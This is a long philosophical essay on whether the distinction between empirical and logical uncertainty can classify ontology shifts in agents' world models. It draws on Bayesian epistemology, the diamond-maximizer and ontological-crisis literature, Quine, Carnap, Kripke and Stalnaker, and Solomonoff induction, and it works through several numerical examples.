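# Is the line between empirical and logical uncertainty sharp enough to classify ontology shifts?

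## What an ontology shift is, and three ways to classify it

An ontology shift is a change in the kinds of things an agent thinks the world contains. Eighteenth-century chemists went through one when they gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, and began to explain fire by oxygen. Such a change could be classified as any of three kinds of learning. The agent may have observed something that favoured one of its hypotheses over another, worked out a consequence of what it already believed, or acquired an idea it had never had.

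Empirical uncertainty is roughly uncertainty about how the world happens to be, and observation removes it. Logical uncertainty is about what follows from things the agent already believes or has specified, and calculation removes it. A wholly new idea fits badly under either heading, since the agent was never uncertain about it. Whether anyone can tell these cases apart sharply enough to classify real ontology shifts matters mostly because an agent may have goals about something that its new account of the world doesn't include.

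### Credences, evidence and utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, whether a person or a program. Its world model is its account of what the world contains and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict observations and the results of its actions. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that the model describes, such as stones, atoms, prices or ghosts.

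Bayesian epistemology, the most developed mathematical theory of partial belief, represents the agent's opinions as credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms. Credences in a set of possibilities, of which exactly one is true, must sum to 1. And when evidence arrives, the agent must conditionalize: it drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. In symbols, for a proposition $X$ and evidence $E$ with non-zero credence,

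$$Cr_{new}(X) = \frac{Cr_{old}(X \text{ and } E)}{Cr_{old}(E)}$$

Suppose an agent finds a clear stone and has credence 0.8 that it is glass and 0.2 that it is a diamond. It drags the stone across a plate of quartz. A diamond always leaves a scratch, while glass has a one-in-eight chance of leaving a streak that looks like a scratch. The agent starts with three possibilities: diamond with a mark (0.2), glass with a mark (0.1) and glass with no mark (0.7). It sees a mark, so the probability of glass with no mark goes to zero. The other two add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives about 0.67 for diamond and 0.33 for glass. Diamond with a mark is still twice as probable as glass with a mark, because the agent would see a mark in either case.

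The rule requires the agent to be certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of its hypotheses, an idealization called logical omniscience. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so an agent whose credences sum to 1 must give it credence 1, however long the proof. Even the stone case relied on this idealization a little, since the agent had to know what "glass" and "diamond" each implied about the quartz. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, illustrates what the idealization leaves out with the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). It seems sensible to give a 50% chance that this digit is odd, even though the rules of arithmetic already fix the answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, compares the ideal reasoner to a video-game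 player who can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given series of button presses would do in a given game.

A utility function represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability it gives that outcome, then adds up the products. It picks the action with the highest total. The function's domain is the set of things to which it assigns utilities. Anything outside the domain has no utility, which is different from having a utility of zero.

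Saying that an agent has a world model can mean only that it behaves as if it had one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recounts the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility relative to some world model. But it may be possible to fit such a model even to purely random behaviour, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its surroundings. Ontology shifts only make sense for a world model in a stronger sense, a description whose parts the agent actually uses to predict and evaluate.

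### From clear stones to isotopes

In the quartz test, the agent changed its mind about which state the world was in, but its set of possible states (glass, diamond, marks on a plate) stayed the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, distinguished this kind of uncertainty, about the state of the world within a model, from uncertainty about which model is correct. An ontology shift changes the set of possible states. News of a diamond mine in the next valley might change all of a diamond collector's plans, but it would not be an ontology shift.

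Suppose an agent wants as many diamonds as possible and describes them as clear, hard stones. First it learns that diamonds are carbon lattices, crystals in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. Later it learns that carbon atoms have nuclei, each with six protons and a number of neutrons that depends on the isotope. This example extends one from LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, in which programmers who know atomic but not nuclear physics build a machine to make as much diamond as it can, and the machine then discovers the nucleus.

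Each discovery makes it less clear what the agent should count as a diamond. A colourless sapphire is a clear hard stone with no carbon lattice, and a black diamond is a carbon lattice that isn't clear, so the agent's old description and its new one pick out different stones. Isotopes raise the further question of whether a lattice of carbon-14 would be a diamond, which the agent has never had to decide. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as the most common form of carbon, but it is heavier because it has eight neutrons instead of six. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which states the goal as exactly as possible, counts as carbon any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons". That settles the question, but writing it required knowing about neutrons.

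The boundary between a shift and an ordinary change of belief is somewhat vague. De Blanc remarked that one might want to eliminate his distinction by specifying a single large model and giving utilities for only some of its states. Under that description, the diamond agent that hears about nuclei has only learned that the world is in a state its goal did not cover. Whether this counts as a shift then depends on which states we count as part of the old model, and we have no list of the states a real agent can consider.

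### Three candidate classifications

The diamond agent's learning may have been a Bayesian update, a logical discovery, or what philosophers call awareness growth, which is coming to consider a hypothesis, distinction or concept that its earlier credences did not cover. The replacement of Newton's theory of gravity by Einstein's general relativity includes a clear example of all three.

The Bayesian update came in 1919, when Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed the Sun deflecting light during a solar eclipse. General relativity entails that massive bodies deflect light. Physicists already had the theory but were unsure of it. The observation ruled out the possibilities in which light goes straight past the Sun, and conditionalization raised the credence of those that remained, including general relativity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, more surprising evidence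 produces a larger rise, because there is more credence to redistribute.

Four years earlier, in 1915, Einstein had become more confident of the theory without any new observation. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun advances at an anomalous rate. Einstein worked through the derivations and found that general relativity entails this while Newton's theory does not. This was a logical discovery, because his data had not changed and a logically omniscient Einstein would have seen the entailment as soon as he had the theory. Conditionalization as usually understood requires credences to stay the same when no new evidence arrives, so it counts Einstein's increased confidence as a mistake, even though his reasoning looks perfectly good.

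Before any of this, somebody had to think of general relativity. Romanovskiy (2022) observes in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis on awareness growth, that nineteenth-century physicists never considered the theory, so they had no opinion about how probable it was. He also gives an everyday example from his own life. Where he comes from, the father's first name determines a child's middle name, and he had lived in the United Kingdom for almost a decade before he realized that parents there can choose any middle name they like.

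Conditionalization doesn't help with such cases. If the old hypotheses already share all of the agent's credence, a new hypothesis $X$ has to start at 0. The credence in "$X$ and $E$" can't exceed the credence in $X$, so the top of the fraction above is also 0, and no evidence $E$ can raise the credence in $X$. One way out is to imagine an agent that starts with credences in every possible proposition, including theories not yet conceived (a prior over every computable hypothesis is the best-known attempt at something like this). Romanovskiy points out that no proposition is new to such an agent, so its awareness can't grow.

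"The agent learned that diamonds are carbon lattices" is compatible with all three classifications. Suppose the agent had long held, as one of several hypotheses, that diamonds were a form of carbon, and then burned one in oxygen and collected only carbon dioxide. That is a Bayesian update. If it instead had a correct theory of atoms and bonds and all the measurements it needed, but had never done the calculation that singles out a carbon lattice, then it made a logical discovery by doing it. If it had no notion of an atom until a chemist explained one, it gained a hypothesis that it could not previously have stated. All three agents finish with the same world model, so the classification depends on what the agent started with and how it reached that model.

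Real shifts are also likely to combine several types. The move to general relativity needed an invention, a calculation and observations of an eclipse, so it seems misguided to classify the whole shift as only one of these. If the classification works at all, it probably works for the individual steps of a shift.

In discussing the diamond problem, LessWrong's *Ontology identification* distinguishes a computational discovery, which changes the most efficient way to represent diamonds, from a physical discovery, which changes what probably constitutes a diamond. It predicts that anyone who built a diamond-making machine would run into computational discoveries long before the machine did any new physics. If that is right, shifts that look like calculation deserve at least as much attention as dramatic ones like the discovery of the nucleus.

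### Why the question arose

The question comes from a problem about goals. De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered an agent whose programmer gives it a utility function over the states of an ontology the programmer understands, and which later upgrades or replaces that ontology. His example was an agent meant to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the motion of atoms. In a quantum ontology atoms are not fundamental, and the agent's new model may not refer to them at all. The original goal then "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and the agent can't plan towards it until someone or something redefines it in the new ontology. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and sketched a method for translating the old utility function into the new model.

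Writers soon applied the term to people too. LessWrong's wiki entry on ontological crises gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, and whose aims, which were based on that view of life, now seem obsolete or even senseless. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argued that people have yet to translate their values into the terms of actual physics. One reader was unconvinced, and replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made it difficult to eat them.

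An ontology shift need not bring an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* suggests that people's values can survive a radical change in their theory of the underlying physics because those values attach to high-level things such as tables and chairs. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds may keep collecting them much as before after it learns chemistry, provided it can still recognize them.

The classification looks useful for identifying which shifts bring a crisis. If the agent has only drawn a consequence of its own beliefs, its goal arguably covered the result already, and the agent just has to compute further. If it has updated among hypotheses it already had, a goal that assigns values under every one of them still applies unchanged. But if its vocabulary has changed, further computing won't produce values for states that the old function didn't cover, and the goal may need a new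 definition.

That claim needs testing, and parts of it already look doubtful. LessWrong's tutorial on the diamond machine describes a version whose hypotheses include universes with other laws of physics, but whose hand-written utility function returns zero on all of them because it finds no carbon atoms there. For this machine, evidence of nuclear physics leads to an ordinary Bayesian update. After the update, it assigns zero utility to nearly all the worlds it thinks it might inhabit, because its credences covered kinds of worlds that its goal did not. The claim about logical discovery is doubtful for a different reason. It assumes that the agent's old beliefs and old goal together had a definite consequence that could be computed, and in the case of the carbon-14 lattice it is hard to say what that consequence would be.

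## Where the line between empirical and logical uncertainty can be drawn

An agent's credences aren't enough to tell whether her uncertainty is empirical or logical. Someone who has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a cup gives a credence of 0.5 to heads. She probably also gives 0.5 to the googolth digit of pi being odd, and she should accept the same bets on both. So the difference must lie in how she could find out, in what she already believes, or in the kind of fact she is asking about. These possibilities suggest different criteria, which classify some fairly ordinary cases differently.

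### Four criteria

The arrival criterion draws the line by how information reaches the agent. Suppose the agent gets information about its surroundings through an observation channel, such as a pair of eyes or a thermometer. A change in its credences is empirical if an input through the channel produced it, and logical if the agent's own processing produced it without any new input.

The provability criterion concerns what the agent already holds. Let $K$ be everything the agent accepts, including definitions and mathematical axioms, and let $K \vdash X$ mean that the agent's rules of inference lead from $K$ to $X$ in finitely many steps. Whether $X$ is true is a logical question for this agent if

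$$K \vdash X \quad \text{or} \quad K \vdash \text{not-}X$$

and an empirical question otherwise. The proof may be far too long for the agent to find.

The necessity criterion does not depend on the agent. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and a necessary truth is one that holds in every possible world. A question is logical if its correct answer is the same in every possible world, and empirical if the answer varies between worlds.

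Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it doesn't rest on experience, apart from the experience needed to understand the question. By the a priori criterion, a question is logical if someone could know its answer a priori, and empirical otherwise.

The arrival criterion classifies episodes of learning, the provability criterion classifies questions relative to a particular agent, and the other two classify questions the same way for every agent. All four still count the covered coin as empirical and working out a digit of pi in one's head as a logical discovery. The table compares that easy case with four harder ones. Its provability column assumes an agent that accepts the usual axioms of mathematics but knows no chemistry.

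| What the agent learns | Arrival | Provability | Necessity | A priori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant digit of pi, computed in the head | logical | logical | logical | logical |
| The same digit, read off a calculator | empirical | logical | logical | logical |
| The four-colour theorem, from a computer proof | empirical | logical | logical | logical, but perhaps nobody knows it that way |
| Water is H₂O | empirical | empirical | logical | empirical |
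| Whether a bet pays, when a die picks which of six digits of pi settles it | some of each | usually empirical | usually empirical | usually empirical |

### Where the criteria disagree

The 100th decimal digit of pi is 9. Suppose a man who doesn't know this gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. He believes his calculator shows the right digit 99% of the time and otherwise shows one of the nine wrong digits, each with equal probability. Before he looks, his credence that the calculator will show a 9 is 0.1, made up of 0.099 for a correct 9 and 0.001 for a mistaken one. It shows a 9, and conditionalizing raises his credence that the digit is 9 to 0.099/0.1, or 0.99. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, like the one from the scratch on the quartz plate, even though the subject is pure mathematics. A logically omniscient person would already have been certain of the 9, so the display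 could have taught her only about the calculator.

The four-colour theorem raises the same issue on a larger scale. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand configurations and having a computer check them, in a calculation too long for anyone to follow by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians know the theorem from experience, because nobody has read the whole proof and they depend on evidence that the computer worked properly. He compared them to a community that accepts a brilliant mathematician's claims without proof because he has been right whenever they could check.

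Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless she has reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement doesn't itself rest on experience. Seeing the printout lets the mathematician take in its message, but it isn't what justifies her belief in the theorem. So her knowledge can be a priori, even though she might be wrong. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker had replied differently to Tymoczko in 1980. They argued that a long hand calculation depends on the reliability of whoever does it, so if computer proofs are empirical, much of older mathematics is too.

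Tymoczko and Burge disagree about whether actual mathematicians know the theorem a priori. A sufficiently patient mind could know it a priori either way, since it could read the whole proof. But anyone classifying one agent's change of world model presumably cares about how that agent came to know something, so the relevant version of the a priori criterion is the disputed one, about how actual agents know things.

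"Water is H₂O" shows that a necessary truth can also be empirical. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, that the word "water" refers to a particular substance, whatever its chemistry turns out to be. If that substance is H₂O, then a possible world whose lakes contain some other clear liquid doesn't have water in its lakes. So water is H₂O in every possible world that has any water. But people needed experiments to discover that water is H₂O, and someone before the eighteenth century who understood the word perfectly well could not have worked it out by thinking.

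Kripke also described the reverse case, a priori knowledge of something that varies between possible worlds. Suppose someone introduces the word "metre" as the name for the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. She knows without measuring that the stick is a metre long at that moment, even though it could have been longer then if somebody had heated it.

"Diamonds are carbon lattices" is the same sort of truth as "water is H₂O". By the necessity criterion, a chemist who burns a diamond and collects carbon dioxide has therefore settled a logical question, even though he could not have settled it by thought alone. The criterion classifies as logical nearly every discovery about what some kind of thing consists of, and such discoveries are a large share of ontology shifts. Whatever its merits in metaphysics, it is the wrong criterion for deciding whether an agent could have reached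 its new model by thinking longer.

Another problem with the bet on pi is that how much of the agent's learning counts as empirical depends on the order in which it learns. Suppose a die selects one of the 91st to 96th decimal digits of pi, and the bet pays if that digit is odd. An agent that has computed none of these digits gives the bet a 0.5 chance of paying. The digits are 3, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 7, four of which are odd, so if the agent computes them all before the throw, its credence rises to 2/3. The die then shows a four, which selects the digit 1, and its credence rises to 1. Calculation has contributed a third of the total rise, and the die the rest. If the agent instead sees the die first, its credence stays at 0.5 until it computes the selected digit, so calculation contributes the whole rise.

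The last row of the table includes "usually" because the digits might all be odd or all be even. The 71st to 76th decimal digits are 0, 6, 2, 8, 6 and 2, so a bet that the die will pick an odd one cannot pay, whatever the die shows. The agent could prove this from the information it already has, which makes its question a logical one, but it can't tell that until it computes the digits. If it treats the six parities as independent coin tosses, it should give a chance of 1 in 32 that the die makes no difference. The line between empirical and logical uncertainty is definite here, but the agent doesn't know which side of it the question is on.

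### An argument for a sharp line

A line is sharp if every case falls on exactly one side. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) discussed agents that carry out whatever plan looked best by their original credences, even after they learn something that makes the plan look worse. A commenter suggested a compromise, in which the agent keeps to its plan whatever it observes but revises it in light of what it computes. This requires a line between observations and computations, and Soto denied that there is a sharp one, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. He added that this philosophical problem might make no practical difference, and assumed for the sake of argument that all the superintelligent agents we care about would draw the line in the same place.

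The commenter replied, "I don't see the fuzziness here", and offered a definition in terms of a prior over universes and an observation channel. One can then define an agent that keeps to that prior whatever it observes, but takes account of any calculation it performs internally. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. The agent has a fixed prior over universes and a fixed observation channel.
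2. All information from outside the agent arrives through that channel.
3. Every other change in the agent's credences is an internal computation.

It would follow that each change is either an update on an observation or the result of a computation, with nothing left over. Real changes are often mixtures, as with the die, but the definition can handle these. Let $E$ be the new input and let $Cr(X \mid E)$ be the credence in $X$ given $E$, which is the fraction that conditionalization uses. Then

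$$Cr_{new}(X) - Cr_{old}(X) = \big[Cr_{old}(X \mid E) - Cr_{old}(X)\big] + \big[Cr_{new}(X) - Cr_{old}(X \mid E)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change that conditionalizing on $E$ would produce by itself. The second is the remaining change, which by premise 3 must come from the agent's own computation. When the agent sees the die before it has computed any digits, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.5. When the man reads his calculator, the first bracket is 0.89 and the second is 0.

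Premise 1 is doubtful for a bounded agent, one with limited computation. A person can specify a prior in a sentence, perhaps by giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs express, without being able to say what credence it gives to rain tomorrow. The agent's actual credences are whatever it has worked out so far, and they change as it keeps working (as do those of the logical inductor, an algorithm described in a later section). If $Cr_{old}$ stands for the specified prior, the agent never had those credences. If it stands for the working credences, the split depends on when the agent did its thinking. The split is then still exact for each step of a known history, but where the agent began and finished isn't enough to determine it.

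Premise 2 may well be true, but it helps less than it seems to, because the channel can carry mathematics. The agent can learn about pi from a calculator, a textbook, a mathematician on the telephone or its own notes. Einstein worked out Mercury's orbit on paper, and every intermediate result he read back reached him through his eyes. Taken literally, the arrival criterion counts much of this standard example of logical discovery as observation.

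One could repair the criterion by ignoring any input that the agent's own earlier actions completely determined, which would exclude the notes. But if the calculator works, the keys the man pressed and the laws of arithmetic completely determine the digit on its screen, so the repair excludes that digit too. This treats the calculator as part of the man's own reasoning, which is perhaps reasonable, but it draws a different line from the commenter's.

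Conversely, an agent can learn about the world by computing. A computation is a physical process, so an agent that runs one may learn, without a separate sensor, that it tires after an hour or that its memory fails in hot weather. *Embedded Agency* raises the underlying difficulty that an agent who is part of its world has no well-defined input and output channels unless somebody decides where the agent stops.

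The trouble with premise 3 matters most for ontology shifts. When Einstein thought of general relativity, he had no relevant new observation. We can call what he did internally a computation, but the theory did not follow from anything he believed before, and an agent could derive the consequences of Newtonian physics forever without arriving at it. The argument gets only two classes because "internal computation" covers both working out a consequence and inventing a hypothesis. If a chemist tells the agent about neutrons instead, the information does come through the channel, but the agent had no earlier credence about neutrons. Neither $Cr_{old}(X)$ nor $Cr_{old}(X \mid E)$ exists, so the equation has nothing to divide.

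Another reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defended the distinction without relying on a channel. This commenter argued that with empirical uncertainty, the agent is choosing between self-consistent hypotheses, so it could still learn from an observation even if it had infinite computing power. With logical uncertainty, only one answer is possible, and the agent is uncertain only because its resources are limited. This account fits the coin and the digit of pi well, but it wrongly assumes that if a question has only one possible answer, computation alone can find it. If Kripke is right, there is only one possible answer to what water consists of, and no computer could find it without chemical data.

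The two criteria classify even some mathematical statements differently. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Most philosophers would still say that such a statement has the same answer in every possible world. If the agent's axioms leave it open, it counts as empirical under the provability criterion, although it's hard to imagine an observation that would settle it. A tidier version would count a question as empirical only if some possible observation, added to $K$, would settle it, and would have a third class for questions that the agent can't settle either from $K$ alone or by adding an observation.

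### Quine's objection and two replies

Soto's denial draws on Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine argued against the distinction between analytic statements, which are supposedly true purely because of what they mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on how the world is. He was willing to start from logical truths such as "no unmarried man is married", which remain true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". His difficulty was with "no bachelor is married", which becomes a logical truth if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". We may do that only if the two expressions are synonyms, and Quine could find no account of synonymy that didn't already rely on analyticity.

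Dictionaries don't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, since they only report synonyms that already exist. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, two expressions can differ in meaning even if exchanging them never makes a true sentence false. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are such a pair. Exchanging expressions is a better test of synonymy if the language includes the word "necessarily", because it isn't necessary that creatures with hearts have kidneys. Quine replied that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic". Someone who designs an artificial language can list its analytic sentences, but the list doesn't explain what "analytic" means. Quine called the belief in a boundary between analytic and synthetic sentences "a metaphysical article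 of faith".

The rest of the paper proposes what Quine later called the web of belief, in which beliefs are tested against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, a scientist can give up the theory, an assumption about the instrument, or, in extreme cases, a law of logic. Quine mentioned proposals to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. A person can also hold on to any statement by changing enough of her other beliefs.

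Quine's argument in *Two Dogmas* leaves the commenter's arrival criterion almost intact, because the criterion doesn't rely on synonymy. Quine also separated sensory input from what a person does with it, since in his picture the web of belief touches experience along its edges. The commenter could therefore accept all of *Two Dogmas* and keep the observation channel. Soto's reply equated computational information with analytic truth and empirical information with synthetic truth, but the commenter's definition requires neither equation.

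The provability criterion is more vulnerable because it depends on what follows from $K$, which requires a settled set of beliefs and settled rules of inference. If an agent can change its logic after a surprising experiment, whether $X$ followed from its earlier beliefs depends on whether we use the old rules or the new ones. It also matters whether $K$ contains "diamonds are carbon lattices" as a definition, and if an agent learned its words from examples, there may be no fact about which of its beliefs are definitions.

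Rudolf Carnap, whose views Quine was attacking, accepted that the distinction depends on a language. In *Meaning Postulates* (1952) he proposed that whoever constructs a language should lay down rules such as "bachelors are not married", and that the analytic sentences are those that follow from these rules by logic. Choosing the rules is a decision about how to use words, and requires no evidence about bachelors. Carnap later agreed with Quine that people may revise any statement, but he distinguished two kinds of revision. A person may change her mind about a statement the rules of her language leave open, or she may change the rules and so adopt a new language.

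Carnap's second sort of revision looks a lot like an ontology shift. On his account, the chemists who gave up phlogiston changed their minds and also replaced the language they reasoned in, for reasons of convenience and fruitfulness that evidence influences but doesn't determine. His scheme has room for all three kinds of learning, because observation and derivation take place within a language and new concepts require a new one. But the whole classification depends on having the language's list of rules. A programmer who writes a world model by hand can supply that list, but nobody has one for eighteenth-century chemists.

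*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) points out instead that people largely agree on which statements to call analytic, including new examples they have never discussed. This agreement would be strange if there were no distinction for them to notice. One example compares two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old child. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, we don't believe him, but we know what would convince us. If he says the child is an adult, we wonder what he means by "adult".

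They also thought Quine asked for too much in wanting a definition of "analytic" that didn't use related notions such as "synonymous" and "necessary". Plenty of respectable concepts can't meet that standard, because people explain them only in terms of one another. They saw no threat in the claim that every statement is open to revision, either. Someone may give up "no bachelor is married" because he now uses "bachelor" differently, but then his concept has changed, and the sentence is still true in its old sense.

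This seems right as a defence of the distinction's existence, and Quine's demand for a non-circular definition does look excessive. But Grice and Strawson needed only clear cases on each side, and agreement about three-year-olds leaves room for many unclear cases in between. Ontology shifts tend to be among the unclear cases. Hilary Putnam gave a good example in *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962). Before Einstein, physicists could treat the formula $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ as the definition of kinetic energy, the energy a body of mass $m$ has because it moves at speed $v$. Special relativity gives a different formula. The two agree closely at everyday speeds, but at half the speed of light the new value is about 24% higher. We could say that physicists discovered the old formula was false, or that they started using "kinetic energy" for something else. Putnam thought that the term had been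 tied to many laws at once, so no single law defined it, and that there was no good answer to whether the old formula was analytic. Grice and Strawson's distinction between changing one's opinion and changing one's concept is real, but it doesn't settle this case.

### Mathematical ignorance as ignorance about language

All the criteria so far count ordinary ignorance of mathematics as logical uncertainty, provided the agent does its own calculating. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) challenges this. Stalnaker identified the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Seven is prime" and "the 100th decimal digit of pi is 9" are both true in every possible world, so on this account they have the same content. Anyone who believes that seven is prime would therefore already believe that the 100th digit is 9.

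Stalnaker explained people's ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what certain sentences say. A woman who wonders about the 100th decimal digit of pi believes the one necessary truth, as everybody does, but she doesn't know whether the sentence "the 100th decimal digit of pi is 9" expresses that truth or a necessary falsehood. What the sentence says is a contingent fact about our language, since the same marks could have meant something else. By the necessity criterion her uncertainty is therefore empirical, even though she will still find the digit by calculation.

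The proposal explains the calculator case well. A working calculator is a physical object whose displays match the sentences that express truths, so reading it gives the man the kind of contingent information he lacked. The proposal explains "Water is H₂O" in a similar way. Before chemistry, people didn't know which substance the word "water" picked out, so they didn't know what the sentence expressed.

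Hartry Field objected that the problem comes back. Suppose the woman knows what "pi", "100th", "decimal digit" and "9" mean, and knows how English puts words together. These facts determine what the whole sentence means. If she still doesn't know what it means, she has failed to draw a consequence of what she knows about language, which is logical ignorance again. Stalnaker could answer that a person's beliefs may form several separate systems, and that calculating brings together information from different ones.

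That answer accounts for calculation, but it also restores much of the distinction between empirical and logical uncertainty that the proposal removed. Receiving information still differs from combining information one already has, and the latter is roughly what counts as a logical discovery under the provability criterion. Stalnaker's account may therefore change which facts an agent is uncertain about without changing which questions the agent could settle by thinking.

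### How far the line depends on the description of the agent

Most of these difficulties have definite answers once the agent is specified in enough detail. The specification must include where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which statements and rules of inference it starts with, which of its beliefs are definitions, and in what order it observes and calculates. The arrival criterion then classifies each step exactly. The provability criterion does too, even if it needs separate classes for invented concepts and undecidable statements, and even if nobody can compute the classification. In this sense the commenter was right, since one can define an agent for which the line is sharp.

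Soto was right that a real agent doesn't come with such a definition, and two reasonable descriptions of it can put the line in different places. Suppose one chemist in a research group measures a stone's density and another uses the figure to calculate the stone's crystal structure. If we treat the second chemist as the agent, the density reached her as an observation. If we treat the whole group as the agent, the observation was the earlier measurement in the laboratory, and the conversation between the two chemists was internal processing. Both descriptions are true, and they predict the same behaviour.

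Individual people raise the same problem. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember and consults his notebook as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. If so, when Otto completes a proof by looking up a lemma in it, his discovery is purely logical, because he used no information from outside his mind. But if his mind ends at his skin, the same discovery is partly empirical.

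The choice of $K$ matters as much as the choice of boundary. Suppose a collector has always used the word "diamond" for clear, hard stones, and has also read that diamonds are carbon lattices. We could describe the chemistry as part of her definition, or as a belief about stones she can already identify. A geologist now proves to her that a certain clear, hard stone contains no carbon. The first description implies that the stone is not a diamond, while the second implies that it is a diamond and that what she read is wrong. Her past behaviour may fit both descriptions equally well if every stone she has called a diamond was both clear and made of carbon.

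A distinction can be relative to a description and still be exact, just as a train's speed is exact even though it depends on what we measure it against. But the choice of reference point doesn't affect whether the train reaches London. If the need to restate a goal depended on whether a discovery was empirical or logical, then for the research group it could depend on whether we count its members as one agent or two, even though their stones and their wish for diamonds would be the same either way.

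## Agents that start with every computable hypothesis

An agent that starts with every hypothesis and knows all their consequences can learn only by observation, so its learning should be the easiest to classify. The best-known design for such an agent comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 that an ideal learner should use computer programs as its hypotheses. A Solomonoff agent's prior, its credences before it sees any evidence, covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that shorter programs express.

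### Programs as hypotheses

A Solomonoff agent receives its observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit per turn, and has to predict the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the programs for some universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets out the procedure in its simplest form:

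1. Before the first bit, the agent gives every program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits.
2. When a bit arrives, the agent removes every program that outputs a different bit at that point, or that never outputs one.
3. The agent's probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1.

If the observations so far form the string $x$, the weight that remains is

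$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is the same string with a 1 on the end. Suppose only three programs survive, one of 5 bits and two of 7 bits. Their weights are 4/128, 1/128 and 1/128. If the short program and one of the long ones output 1 next, the agent gives that bit a probability of 5/6.

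The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so longer programs must get less weight for the total to stay finite. Halving the weight with each extra bit isn't enough on its own, because the $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits would have a combined weight of 1 for every $N$, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The machine therefore accepts only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at 1 or less.

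Some hypotheses give a probability for the next bit instead of a definite prediction, so a single bit may not rule them out. The agent then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability $P_i(x)$ that hypothesis $i$ gave to the bit $x$ that arrived, and rescales the weights:

$$w_{new}(i) = \frac{w_{old}(i)\,P_i(x)}{\sum_j w_{old}(j)\,P_j(x)}$$

This is conditionalization, and removing a program is the special case in which $P_i(x)$ is 0. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the sum over programs and the weighted mixture of hypotheses give the same class of priors.

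The agent needs logical omniscience to remove programs, because it has to know what every program outputs, including those that run for a billion years between one bit and the next. It also has to recognize the programs that will never output another bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can recognize all of them.

A better design can't avoid this, by an argument that Putnam published in 1963 and Sterkenburg restates briefly. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of 0.5 or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But however much of the sequence the predictor has seen, it never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5. So an agent that learns every computable pattern can't be computable.

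### A new model overtakes an old one

Suppose an agent's old model of matter takes 10 bits to write as a program, and a new model, with different kinds of things in it, takes 14. (Real theories would take far more, but only the difference matters here.) The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-14}$, so the prior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the old model. The agent then makes a series of observations, each with probability 0.5 on the old model and 0.8 on the new one. Each is 1.6 times as probable on the new model, so after $n$ observations the odds in favour of the old model are $16/1.6^n$. If the agent gives hardly any weight to other programs, its credences change as follows.

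| Observations | Odds, old to new | Credence in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.9 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1 to 1.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1 to 6.9 | 0.87 |

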